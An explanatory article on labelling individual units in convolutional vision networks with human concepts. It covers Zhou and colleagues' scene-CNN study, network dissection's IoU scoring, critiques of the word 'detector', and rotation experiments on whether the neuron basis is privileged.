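# Labelling single neurons in vision networks with human concepts, and how that work led to mechanistic interpretability

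## What is a unit in a vision network, and why look for concepts in it?

Unit labelling is a method for studying artificial neural networks that process images. A researcher takes one of the many small components of a trained network, called units, and tries to establish whether it responds to something people have a word for, such as a tree, a lamp or a striped texture. Much of the work came from MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory between 2014 and 2020. It later contributed to mechanistic interpretability, the field in which researchers try to work out the algorithms that trained networks carry out. Giving each unit a single label has since become less common in that field, mainly because a layer can represent more features than it has units, which researchers call superposition.

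Nobody writes the rules a vision network uses to tell a kitchen from a bedroom. Training adjusts millions of numerical weights until the network gives the right answers, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading the weights alone. Researchers therefore looked for units that matched familiar concepts, which would let a person follow at least part of the route from pixels to answer.

### From pixels to activation maps

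A convolutional layer moves small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. At each position, it multiplies each pixel under the filter by the matching weight and adds up the products. For example, a grey image four pixels high and five wide, in which every row is 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, shows a bright vertical bar on a dark background. One filter might be two pixels by two, with −1 in both cells of its left column and +1 in both cells of its right column. The sum is 0 on the dark background and 2 at the bar's left edge, where the filter's left column covers dark pixels and its right column covers bright ones. It is 0 inside the bar and −2 at the bar's right edge. The filter fits at three heights and four horizontal positions, so the result is a grid of 12 numbers in which every row is 0, 2, 0, −2.

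The layer then applies the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero: relu(x) = max(x, 0). Each row becomes 0, 2, 0, 0. The resulting grid, called the activation map, is high where the image goes from dark to bright, reading left to right, and zero everywhere else, including where it goes from bright to dark. Without ReLU or another nonlinear function between them, stacked layers would be equivalent to one large weighted sum.

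A unit, or neuron, is one such filter together with the activation map it produces. A layer is a set of units that share the same input. The second layer's filters run over the first layer's activation maps, with separate weights for each map, so a second-layer unit can respond to corners by combining vertical and horizontal edges.

Each value in an activation map has a receptive field, which is the part of the image that can affect that value. In the example, it is two pixels by two. A second layer with filters of the same size would have receptive fields of three by three, and the fields keep growing with depth.

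AlexNet, the 2012 network used in most of the early studies, works the same way on a larger scale. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes its layout. The first layer has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels, which move across the image four pixels at a time. The fifth and last convolutional layer has 256 units. Max pooling follows some of the layers, keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood and so shrinking the maps. After the convolutional layers, there are two layers of 4,096 units each, in which every unit gives one number for the whole image. The output layer then has one unit for each of 1,000 categories.

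At any one position in the image, the fifth layer yields 256 numbers, one from each unit. A direction is a weighted sum of these numbers, with a chosen weight for each unit. If one unit responded to fur and another to stripes, a direction that weighted both equally and ignored the other 254 would give high values on tigers. The simplest direction is a single unit, with a weight of one for that unit and zero for all others. The 256 single-unit directions make up the neuron basis. The layer has infinitely many other directions, and nothing in the arithmetic so far guarantees that concepts will correspond to those in the neuron basis.

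### Local and distributed codes

Researchers have long disputed whether concepts should correspond to single units. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) described the two options in *Distributed Representations*. In a local code, each thing the network represents has its own unit. In a distributed code, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things.

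A local code is easy to read because a theorist can name each unit, but it uses units inefficiently. Ten units that are either on or off can stand for only ten things under a local code, while a distributed code can draw on their 1,024 different patterns. Hinton and his co-authors cared more about another advantage of distributed codes, generalisation. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the connections of the units that are active for "chimpanzee", it will also shift its estimate for gorillas, because the two patterns share units. With one unit per animal, that transfer needs an extra mechanism. The drawback of a distributed code is interference, which makes it hard to represent chimpanzees and onions at the same time when both are patterns over the same units.

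An image classifier has a local code at its output by design, because each category has its own unit there. Training determines whether the hidden layers between input and output also have one, so researchers have to examine the trained network to find out.

Neuroscientists had been looking for concepts in single neurons for some time. The extreme version of the local code is the "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* traces the idea to Jerome Lettvin and Jerzy Konorski in the 1960s. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) reported the best-known evidence on the idea in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. They worked with eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains so that doctors could find the source of their seizures. In a first session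 they showed a patient about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects, and noted which pictures made some unit fire. (A "unit" here is one neuron, or a few that the electrode cannot tell apart.) In a later session they showed three to eight different views of the subject of each picture that had made a unit fire.

Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to varied pictures of the same person, building, animal or object. In a set of 87 pictures, one unit fired for all seven photographs that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone and for none of the others. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name.

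Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that they had found grandmother cells. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different individuals, or to an individual and an object. The team also argued that if each cell responded to only one picture, they would have been very lucky to find it in a half-hour session, so each cell probably responds to several. The Aniston unit turned out to respond to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, as well.

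*Network Dissection*, a 2017 paper by Bau, Zhou and colleagues at MIT, cites the 2005 recordings and compares its own method to this search procedure. The steps are to assemble known concepts, record how each unit responds, and look for the best match. An artificial network has no such time limit, since a researcher can record every unit on as many images as the computer can handle.

### Looking at the images that excite a unit most

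The first widely used way of inspecting units was to collect the images that activate them most. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) did this for a network much like AlexNet in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. For a random selection of units in each layer, they found the nine strongest activations across a set of test images and cut out the corresponding image patches. Beside each patch they placed a reconstruction of the part of it that had activated the unit. They made each reconstruction by setting all other activations in the layer to zero and running the network's operations backwards, layer by layer, to the pixels.

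The pictures suggested that units in later layers respond to more complex patterns. Units in the second layer responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, and units in the third to text and to textures such as mesh. Units in the fourth layer responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and units in the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards and dogs in various poses. The pictures also showed faults in AlexNet's first two layers, so Zeiler and Fergus chose smaller filters and a shorter step, and the classifier became more accurate.

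Their paper also contains two warnings. The nine patches for one fifth-layer unit seemed to have nothing in common until the reconstructions showed that the unit was responding to the grass in the background. Someone who saw only the patches could easily have misnamed the unit. In a second test, they slid a grey square over a photograph of a car. The strongest unit in the fifth layer was responding to lettering on the car, but the classifier's answer depended most on the wheel.

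Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) raised a more basic objection in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*. Even if the ten images that excite a unit most all show cats, we don't know how the unit responds to other cats. A real cat cell must fire for nearly all cats (high recall) and for little else (high precision). They tested the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer against this standard on 20 object classes. Only a few classes, including bicycles, people, cars and cats, had a unit that came close. They then counted how many units a simple classifier needed to reach 90 per cent of the performance it had with all 256. It needed 15 units for people, 100 each for cows and sofas, and around 30 to 40 for most classes. By this measure, the layer had a distributed code with a few local exceptions.

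### Object detectors in a network trained on scenes

All of this work used networks trained to name objects. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, instead studied a convolutional neural network (CNN) trained to recognise scenes. They chose scenes partly because the parts of a scene are much less arbitrary than the parts of an object. A network could divide a dog into parts in many equally useful ways, but a bedroom has obvious parts, such as a bed, a lamp and a window. If the network recognised scenes by detecting the objects in them, that would be easy to see.

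"Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs" compared two networks with AlexNet's design. Places-CNN had learned from 2.4 million photographs to choose among 205 scene categories, and got 50.0 per cent right. ImageNet-CNN had learned 1,000 object categories from 1.3 million photographs. The training labels for Places-CNN gave only the scene category, without naming objects such as beds or lamps or marking where they were in the picture.

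A first experiment suggested that Places-CNN relied on objects to recognise scenes. The team took photographs that the network classified correctly and repeatedly removed the segment that mattered least to the score, stopping when the classification became wrong. The reduced bedroom images still included the bed in 87 per cent of cases, but the wall in only 28 per cent. The bookstore images still included the bookcase in 96 per cent of cases.

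To see what drove a particular unit, they measured its receptive field instead of relying on the theoretical one. They took the images that excited the unit most and made about 5,000 copies of each, covering a different patch of 11 by 11 pixels in each copy. A place mattered to the unit if covering it changed the activation. In the fifth layer after pooling, the theoretical field is a square with sides of 195 pixels, but the measured field averaged 72 pixels a side, about a seventh of the area. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) later also found that the effective field fills only a fraction of the theoretical one. With the smaller fields, the team could crop each image to the region that affected the unit.

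They then showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, the 60 cut-down images that activated a unit most strongly. Each worker described in their own words what the images had in common, marked those that did not fit, and assigned the concept to one of six groups: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes. The team used three images that obviously should not fit to check workers' attention. A unit's precision was the share of images that fitted the worker's description, and the team treated a unit as having a clear meaning if its precision was above 75 per cent. Around 60 per cent of the units in each layer met this threshold.

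In both networks, the early layers had more units for lines and colours, and the late layers had more for objects and scenes. In the last convolutional layer of Places-CNN, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. Of these, 15 responded to buildings, 9 to people and 6 to lamps, each to a different type of lamp. The same layer of ImageNet-CNN had 15 units for dogs, which is less surprising because ImageNet has many animal categories.

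Surprisingly, Places-CNN had more object units than the network trained to name objects. A scene classifier could have relied on textures, overall layout or fragments that make no sense to people. Antonio Torralba, one of the senior authors, raised that last possibility in MIT News' *Object recognition for free* (2015). The number of units for an object class correlated more strongly with how often that object was the best clue for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how common it was in a separate collection of scenes (0.54).

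Torralba acknowledged that the units without an object label might detect objects badly or detect things that have no name, or that training might have been incomplete.

A unit's 60 strongest images can be used to measure its precision at the very top of its range but not its recall, which was the complaint of Agrawal and colleagues. Gale and colleagues later showed how large the gap between the two can be, using AlexNet with ImageNet's own category labels in place of human raters. For one unit in the sixth layer, 59 of the top 60 images were Monarch butterflies, a precision of 98 per cent. But the image set held 1,241 Monarchs, so 95 per cent of them fell below that cut-off, and 72 did not activate the unit at all. Lowering the threshold to catch most of the Monarchs let in so many other images that they made up over 99 per cent of what passed. A unit of this kind does respond to something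 that Monarchs often have, but calling it a butterfly detector overstates how well it identifies them.

Zhou and colleagues had taken a step towards a harder test. They ran Places-CNN on 8,220 photographs in which people had already outlined and named the objects, and checked how well a unit's active region matched the outline of its object. Many units matched well. But the label being tested still came from a Mechanical Turk worker, and the team had to translate the workers' free wording into the database's categories by hand.

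Labelling units by hand is hard to extend to whole networks. AlexNet's five convolutional layers contain 1,376 units, so even with one worker per unit, people would have to look at more than 80,000 images, and later networks are far larger. The number of object units found also depends on the procedure. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) used descriptions from three raters per unit and had other people confirm them. They found 114 object units in the fifth layer of a scene-trained AlexNet, compared with 141 in the earlier count. They judged that human evaluation could not scale to networks such as ResNet, a much deeper design from 2015. If outlined photographs could be used to check a label that a person had proposed, perhaps they could also be used to choose the label for every unit, by the same standard in every network,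 without anyone looking at the unit first.

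## How does network dissection give a unit a label?

Network dissection scores every unit in a layer against a fixed list of concepts and names the unit after the concept that fits it best. Bau and colleagues began with photographs in which people had marked the pixels that show a tree, a wheel or a piece of wood. Bau and colleagues then marked where each unit responds most strongly in the same photographs. If those places match the trees better than they match anything else on the list, the unit gets the label "tree". The method works on any convolutional network without extra training, because a researcher only has to run the network on the photographs and compare its responses with the marked pixels.

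### The list of concepts

The photographs come from Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled dataset", which the team assembled from five existing collections. Scenes came from ADE, objects and parts from ADE and two Pascal collections, materials from OpenSurfaces, and textures from the Describable Textures Dataset. A program then gave every pixel one of eleven common colour names. Broden contains more than 60,000 images, according to Bau's doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (2021).

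| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

Bau and colleagues count 1,197 concepts in total. The counts for the six categories add up to 1,376, probably because some words belong to more than one category.

The collections used different names for the same things, so the team merged synonyms until each concept had one English word. They ignored positions such as "left" and "top", excluded 29 names that were too general, such as "machine" for a car, and dropped any concept with fewer than ten images. One pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel marked "left front cat leg" in the original collection is labelled cat, leg and black in Broden. Scene and texture labels apply to the whole image, and the rest apply to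 individual pixels.

### From activation map to label

The researcher runs every image in Broden through the network and records the unit's activation map for each one. Units differ in the size of their outputs, so the researcher sets a separate threshold T for what counts as a strong response from each unit k. T is chosen so that the unit's activation a exceeds it at 0.5 per cent of all positions in all the images: P(a > T) = 0.005.

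Activation maps are much coarser than photographs. In the last convolutional layer of the VGG-16 network, the map has 14 by 14 values for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The method therefore stretches the map to the size of the labelled image, placing each value at the centre of its receptive field and filling the gaps with weighted averages of the nearest values. The unit's mask marks a pixel as "on" if the stretched map reaches T there, and "off" otherwise.

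The labels in Broden provide a mask of the same kind for each concept. To compare the two, Bau and colleagues used intersection over union (IoU), a standard measure of how well two areas match:

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

M(x) is the unit's mask on image x, and L(x) is the concept's mask. The vertical bars mean the number of pixels, so the top line is the number of pixels in both masks and the bottom line is the number in at least one. The score is 0 if the masks never overlap and 1 if they are identical. The method adds up these counts over all the images before dividing, so a unit that fires on many images without the concept gets a lower score.

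The sums leave out images that have no labels in the concept's category. A close-up from the texture collection might show a dog's fur, but nobody outlined objects in that collection, so there would be no way to tell whether a dog unit's response was correct.

The unit takes the name of the concept with the highest IoU. If that IoU is above 0.04, the unit counts as a concept detector. Several units can have the same label, so Bau and colleagues summarised each layer by its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts with at least one detector. Ten dog units and one lamp unit make two unique detectors. They found that changing the cut-off changed the number of detectors in every network but not how the networks ranked.

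### What a score means

Suppose the images have 1,000,000 positions. A unit fires above its threshold on 5,000 of them, which is 0.5 per cent. Cars cover 20,000 positions, and the two areas overlap on 2,000. The union is 5,000 + 20,000 − 2,000 = 23,000 positions, and the IoU is 2,000/23,000 ≈ 0.087. This is more than twice the cut-off, so the unit counts as a car detector. Its precision is 40 per cent, because 2,000 of the 5,000 positions where it fires are on cars. Its recall is 10 per cent, because it fires on 2,000 of the 20,000 car positions.

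The highest possible IoU in this example is 0.25, because even if all 5,000 positions were on cars, the union would be 20,000. When a concept covers a share c of the positions and c is at least 0.5 per cent, the highest possible IoU is 0.005/c. A concept that covers 12.5 per cent of positions or more therefore cannot pass the cut-off, because 0.005/0.125 = 0.04. Common colours are the most likely to be excluded this way. Eleven colour names share all the pixels, so each covers about 9 per cent on average, and the most common probably cover more than 12.5 per cent. A concept that covers 0.02 per cent of positions or less cannot pass either, because the unit's own mask is so much larger.

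This arithmetic assumes that the threshold and the score use the same images, but the threshold comes from all of Broden, while the score uses only images with labels in the concept's category. A unit may fire more or less often than usual in those images. If it fired on 2 per cent of positions in the texture images, its score for a texture covering 12.5 per cent of those positions could be as high as 0.16. Stretching the activation map can also change the share of positions above the threshold.

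The cut-off is low. For the cars in the example, an IoU of 0.04 needs an overlap of about 960 positions, which means a precision of 19 per cent and a recall of 5 per cent. A unit can thus count as a car detector even if four-fifths of its strongest responses are to something else. The cut-off is still well above chance, since a unit whose firing had nothing to do with cars would overlap with them on about 100 positions, for an IoU of 0.004. Passing the cut-off therefore shows that a unit's strongest responses are associated with the concept, but the association can be loose.

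Scores vary widely. On the method's project page, Bau and colleagues show some of the best units from networks trained to recognise scenes. In ResNet-152, a train unit scores 0.293 and a dog unit 0.216. In VGG-16, the best house unit on the page scores 0.070.

### Do people agree with the labels?

The team checked the labels on AlexNet, trained on the scene collection Places205. They used the human descriptions from the earlier study by Zhou and colleagues as a standard, and treated a unit as interpretable if workers on Mechanical Turk had confirmed its description. For each interpretable unit, workers then saw 15 images, with the regions where the unit responded most strongly highlighted, and said whether a given phrase described most of them. Some phrases came from people and some from network dissection, and the workers did not know which were which, according to Zhou and colleagues' longer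 account of the method.

| AlexNet layer | Interpretable units | Human descriptions judged descriptive | Dissection labels judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Workers accepted the labels most often in the fifth layer, where many units respond to objects. Bau and colleagues attributed the poor result in the first layer to Broden, which has too few words for the simple patterns found there. In the fifth layer, workers accepted 75 per cent of dissection's labels for object units. For scene units, they accepted 86 per cent of dissection's labels and 81 per cent of the human descriptions. For texture units, they accepted only 39 per cent of dissection's labels, compared with 96 per cent of the human descriptions.

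In some disagreements, people and the algorithm described the same pattern differently. People called one fourth-layer unit "windows", but the closest match in Broden was the texture "chequered". The algorithm labelled another unit "crosswalk", which people had described as "horizontal lines".

The comparison somewhat favours the human descriptions, since each had already passed one round of approval before the vote. But the test leaves out the 62 fifth-layer units without a valid human description, so it doesn't measure how good dissection's labels are for those units. And because the workers saw only each unit's strongest images, as in the 2014 study, the 71 per cent does not measure recall.

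### Which networks have more detectors?

As in 2014, simple patterns dominated AlexNet's early layers, and more detectors for objects and parts appeared in the fifth layer. According to Bau's thesis, that layer of the scene-trained network had 72 unique detectors: 32 for objects, 25 for textures, 6 for scenes, 6 for parts, 2 for materials and 1 for a colour.

As in the 2014 study, training on scenes led to more detectors than training on objects. Networks trained on Places365, which has 365 scene categories, had the most, followed by those trained on Places205 and then ImageNet. Part of this difference may come from the counting method, since the 15 dog units in the 2014 ImageNet network would count as only one unique detector. Broden's vocabulary may also suit scene networks better, because all of its scene names and many of its objects come from ADE, a collection of labelled scenes.

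Of the architectures compared, ResNet had the largest number of unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Bau and colleagues concluded that deeper networks seem to allow more interpretable units. But depth can't be the whole explanation, because DenseNet-161 came second despite having more layers than ResNet-152.

The size of a layer also affects how many unique detectors it has. The layer tested in ResNet-152 has more than 2,000 units, while AlexNet's has 256. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that the count might favour large networks, and widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer raised its count, up to a point. VGG scored highest when they divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units. They still preferred the plain count because it better reflects the variety of concepts that a network has units for. Which of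 ResNet and VGG is "more interpretable" therefore depends on whether one cares about the range of concepts in a layer or the chance that a given unit adds a new one.

The team also tested self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks that need no human labels, such as adding colour to grey photographs, solving jigsaw puzzles made from pictures or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. In the longer study they examined 12 of these, nearly all based on AlexNet. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and none matched the networks trained on ImageNet or Places.

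Each network's detectors fit its training task fairly well. The colouring network, which takes only grey images as input, had almost no colour detectors. The sound network had some detectors for people and cars, which make noise. Bau and colleagues hypothesised that units come to represent whatever concepts the task requires. Zhou and colleagues later found many object detectors in a small ResNet they had trained from scratch to help write captions for photographs. This is consistent with the hypothesis, since captions name objects, although they don't mark where the objects are.

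Some training choices also affected which detectors a network learned. Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. Without it, AlexNet had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, but nearly the same accuracy (49.2 per cent instead of 50.0). Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, considerably lowered the number of detectors. Starting from different random weights made little difference.

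In a standard training run of 300,000 steps, with 256 images per step, detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 steps. A unit's label could change during training. Two units labelled "road" later became detectors, one for cars and the other for airplanes. The team found no general pattern of texture detectors turning into object detectors.

Units also changed when Zhou and colleagues took an ImageNet-trained network and trained it further on Places365. Of the 256 units in the fifth layer, 139 kept their labels. One unit that had responded to white dogs became a waterfall detector, and two other dog units became detectors for horses and cows. Among the 117 units that changed, the old and new concepts had a similar shape in 47 cases, a similar texture in 31 and a similar colour in 18. Many units therefore seem to have kept part of the visual pattern they responded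 to, which a label such as "dog" can obscure.

Networks with more unique object detectors tended to do better on a new task, recognising 40 kinds of human action. The team tested this by training a simple classifier on the outputs of each network's last convolutional layer. The best result, however, came from a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, which had fewer such detectors than the same design trained on Places365. This correlation cannot show that the classifier relied on the labelled units.

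### Replacing hand-made outlines with a model

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), the MIT group replaced Broden's hand-made outlines with a segmentation model to locate each concept. This second neural network predicts what each pixel of an image shows. It was trained on ADE and could produce masks for any photograph.

Bau and colleagues give two advantages of this change on the paper's web page. Researchers can test a network on the kind of images it learned from, and they can also test networks that generate images, which have no human outlines. The method has since spread to neuroscience. In *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* (2026), researchers trained networks to predict how brain regions respond to pictures, then used an adapted form of dissection to describe individual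 voxels, the small volumes of tissue that a brain scan measures. They could use images from Places365 that the people in the scanner had never seen.

The new list had 1,825 concepts, although Bau and colleagues' figures for each category add up to 1,823 (335 objects, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours). There are so many parts because the team added the top, bottom, left and right halves of each type of object. The list no longer includes scenes or textures. The team also changed the threshold so that a unit's mask covers its top 1 per cent of positions, but kept the cut-off at 0.04. By the same arithmetic as before, a concept can now cover up to 25 per cent of positions and still pass. Because of these changes, the counts from 2017 and 2020 are not comparable.

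The team applied the new version to VGG-16, trained on Places365. The 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Units two layers earlier matched only 28 objects but 25 parts, the most parts in any layer. Units that match whole objects thus appear mainly at the end of the network, as they had in AlexNet.

The segmentation model makes many mistakes. Its mean IoU was 23.4 per cent for objects, 28.8 per cent for parts and 54.2 per cent for materials. A unit's score now measures its agreement with the model's predictions, so a unit that correctly fires on a lamp gets a lower score if the model misses the lamp. If the model and the unit both mistake a shiny roof for a car, the error raises the unit's score.

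The team therefore tested one unit without relying on the segmentation model. Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer had the label "airplane", with an IoU of 9.0 per cent. The network's training categories included airfields, hangars and runways, but not airplanes. Bau and colleagues used the unit to classify images from ImageNet, which have human category labels and were not in the network's training data. They counted an image as an airplane if the unit's highest activation anywhere in it exceeded 23.4.

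This rule distinguished ImageNet's two airplane categories, airliners and warplanes, from the others with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of airplane images that the rule accepts and the share of other images that it rejects, so guessing would give 50 per cent. A unit can therefore be quite good at detecting whether an image contains an airplane even if its mask matches airplanes poorly. One reason is that the mask includes only the top 1 per cent of positions, so it may cover only a small part of each airplane.

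Even with this result, most images that pass the rule could show something other than an airplane. Suppose the unit makes both kinds of error at a rate of 14.4 per cent, and each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories has 1,000 images. Then 1,712 of the 2,000 airplane images would pass, along with about 143,700 images of other things, so only about one passing image in 85 would show an airplane. The actual mix of errors may differ, but because airplane images are rare, even a moderate rate of false alarms can produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

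### Is a labelled unit really a detector?

Network dissection can only give a unit a label from its list of concepts. Zhou and colleagues mention that a unit might respond to "the corner of a room", which is not a concept in Broden. A unit for the legs of wooden stools would also score badly, because the legs make up only a small part of the area labelled "chair". A unit without a label may therefore still respond to something specific, and later researchers tried to address this problem by writing labels in free text. The method also misses any concept that several units represent together, because it scores each unit separately.

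Network dissection also considers only a unit's strongest activations. Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of this by varying the threshold to keep between the top 0.25 and the top 4 per cent of positions. At 0.5 per cent, one unit matched paintings best and another matched horses. When they included weaker activations, both units matched the colour brown best. They chose a tight threshold because it brings out such specific preferences. These preferences are real, but the next layer receives the whole activation map, including the weaker values, so "horse" describes only a small part of what the unit passes on.

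Finally, Bau and colleagues recognised that a unit could pass the cut-off for several concepts, but they used only the best match in their analysis. The project page shows unit 759 in one layer of GoogLeNet as an airplane unit, with an IoU of 0.144, but the researchers note that it responds to white ellipsoids as well as jets. Another unit in the same layer responds to both horses and dogs. Using one label per unit makes units easy to count, but the list of labels doesn't show which units respond to more than one thing.

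Gale and colleagues (*Vision Research*, 2020) objected to the word "detector". They took units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that network dissection had identified as object detectors, and tested how well they could classify objects. The units had low hit rates (another name for recall) and high false-alarm rates (the share of images without the object that activate the unit). Gale and colleagues concluded that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

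This result is consistent with the IoU scores, because Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if its IoU is above 0.04, and the car unit in the worked example passes easily with a recall of 10 per cent. The labels can still be meaningful, since a unit can respond to airplanes far more than to other things and yet raise many false alarms. ImageNet's category labels can also exaggerate the errors, because each photograph gets only one. A car unit that fires on a car in the background of a picture labelled "dog" would count as wrong. Even so, Gale and colleagues have the better argument about the word "detector", because in ordinary use a detector needs both high recall and high precision, and a unit can pass the cut-off with neither.

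The MIT group does not seem to have replied to them directly. Bau comes closest in his thesis, where he accepts that single neurons "are not perfect matches" for concepts that people find meaningful. He defends the more modest claim that single neurons match such concepts much better than arbitrary combinations of neurons do. That claim can hold even if no unit is a reliable detector, because it only compares single units with other directions in the same layer.

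## Are single units better places to look than other directions?

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that random combinations of units look just as meaningful as single units. Bau's later claim that single neurons match concepts better than arbitrary combinations contradicts this. If the earlier result were right, there would be little point in labelling single units, because a researcher could pick any direction in a layer and find a concept there.

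### What random directions look like

Szegedy and colleagues started from the usual search for the images that activate a unit most. Let φ(x) be the list of a layer's activations for image x, and let e be a list with a 1 for the chosen unit and a 0 for every other unit. The usual search looks for the images with the highest φ(x)·e. They replaced e with a list of random weights, v, and looked for the images with the highest φ(x)·v.

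Szegedy and colleagues compared single units with random directions in two networks, using images that the networks had not seen in training. In a convolutional network that reads handwritten digits, the top images for one unit all had a round stroke in the lower half, and those for another had a straight diagonal stroke. The top images for random directions looked just as consistent, with one set showing digits that had a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the top photographs also seemed to belong together whether they came from a unit or a random direction. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that "the space, rather than the individual units" contains the information about meaning.

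This is weak evidence, because Szegedy and colleagues judged the rows by eye and looked only at the top few images. If a network gives similar activations to similar images, the images that score highest along almost any direction will tend to resemble each other. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that this kind of analysis doesn't explain how the network behaves on other inputs. Agrawal and colleagues later raised the same objection about single units.

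### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues repeated the comparison with network dissection, which scores a direction on the whole Broden dataset. They reasoned that if most directions match some concept, replacing the units with other directions should change which concepts are found but not how many. If training aligns concepts with units in particular, the number should fall.

Network Dissection applied a random rotation, Q, to the 256 units in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205. A rotation replaces the units with an equal number of new directions, each a weighted sum of all the old units. With only two units, a and b, a rotation by 45 degrees gives the new values (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2, so activations of 3 and 1 become about 2.83 and −1.41. The rotation loses no information, since anyone who knows it can recover the original 3 and 1.

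Bau and colleagues then dissected each new direction as if it were a unit. The rotated layer had 80 per cent fewer unique detectors, which would leave about 14 if the layer started with the 72 reported in Bau's thesis.

They also rotated the layer part of the way. A rotation in 256 dimensions turns 128 separate planes, each by its own angle. The partial rotation Q^α multiplies all these angles by α, so α = 0 leaves the layer unchanged and α = 1 gives the full rotation. The number of unique detectors fell as the rotation increased.

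The rotated network still computes the same function. If f is the network up to the fifth layer and g is the rest, the network's output for image x is g(f(x)). The rotation Q changes the fifth layer's output from f(x) to r = Qf(x). The new upper part, g′(r) = g(Qᵀr), reverses the rotation before applying g, so the final output is the same for every image. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate but differ greatly in how many of their units match concepts.

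Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a network could learn from rotated activations without anyone reversing the rotation by hand. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet trained on Places365 and retrained the upper layers from scratch. Accuracy rose from 50.3 to 51.9 per cent with the original activations and to 51.7 per cent with rotated ones. They then repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on Places365 and on ImageNet. Both networks lost many of their detectors, and the Places365 network, which had more to begin with, lost more.

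One of their examples helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. A rotated direction labelled "head" had a lower IoU over the whole dataset than the best single unit for heads, but its top images looked so consistent that someone who saw only top images would have thought the two equally good. The rotation experiment is better evidence because it scored every direction against the same outlines on tens of thousands of images. Some random directions still matched concepts, since about a fifth of the detectors remained after rotation.

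### Does batch normalisation rotate the units?

Bau and colleagues used the rotation result to explain why batch normalisation reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet, even though accuracy rose from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent. They suggested that batch normalisation "whitens" the activations, which evens out differences in scale and lets the network easily rotate its axes during training. This might affect the units in much the same way as a random rotation.

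They presented this as an intuition and did not test it. One reason to doubt it is that batch normalisation rescales each unit separately, so it cannot rotate a layer by itself. ResNet and DenseNet also use batch normalisation, yet they had more unique detectors than AlexNet, though in wider layers. Batch normalisation may have made alignment with units less likely in AlexNet, but it clearly doesn't prevent such alignment.

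### Why training might favour units

ReLU is a reason to expect concepts to line up with units, while the weighted sums in a layer are not. Suppose two units have the values 2 and −2, which ReLU turns into 2 and 0. Rotating the original values by 45 degrees before ReLU would make them 0 and about −2.83. ReLU would then turn both into 0, and no later layer could recover the signal. If the rotation came after ReLU instead, the next layer's weights could undo it.

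ReLU also lets a unit filter out weak evidence. A unit can add up signs of a dog, such as fur and a muzzle, and subtract a fixed amount, so that its output stays at zero until the evidence is strong enough. The network cannot apply this cut-off directly to a sum spread over many units, because ReLU acts on each unit separately. Training may therefore favour giving a concept its own unit when the next layer works better with weak evidence filtered out.

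A privileged basis is a set of directions that a network's operations treat differently from others. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports an experiment that replaced activation functions such as ReLU with new ones that act along directions other than the single units. The activations then clustered around the new directions instead of the units, which suggests that the activation function makes the neuron basis privileged. However, the experiment only shows where activations cluster, and a cluster need not match a concept that people can name.

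A theorem in *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) helps explain why two networks might end up with the same units. It assumes that, in each of two consecutive layers, a linear map plus a constant shift converts one network's values before ReLU into the other's. ReLU has a kink at zero, so each unit creates a kink in the next layer's values where its input crosses zero. A linear map cannot remove that kink, so the other network must have a unit that creates a kink in the same place.

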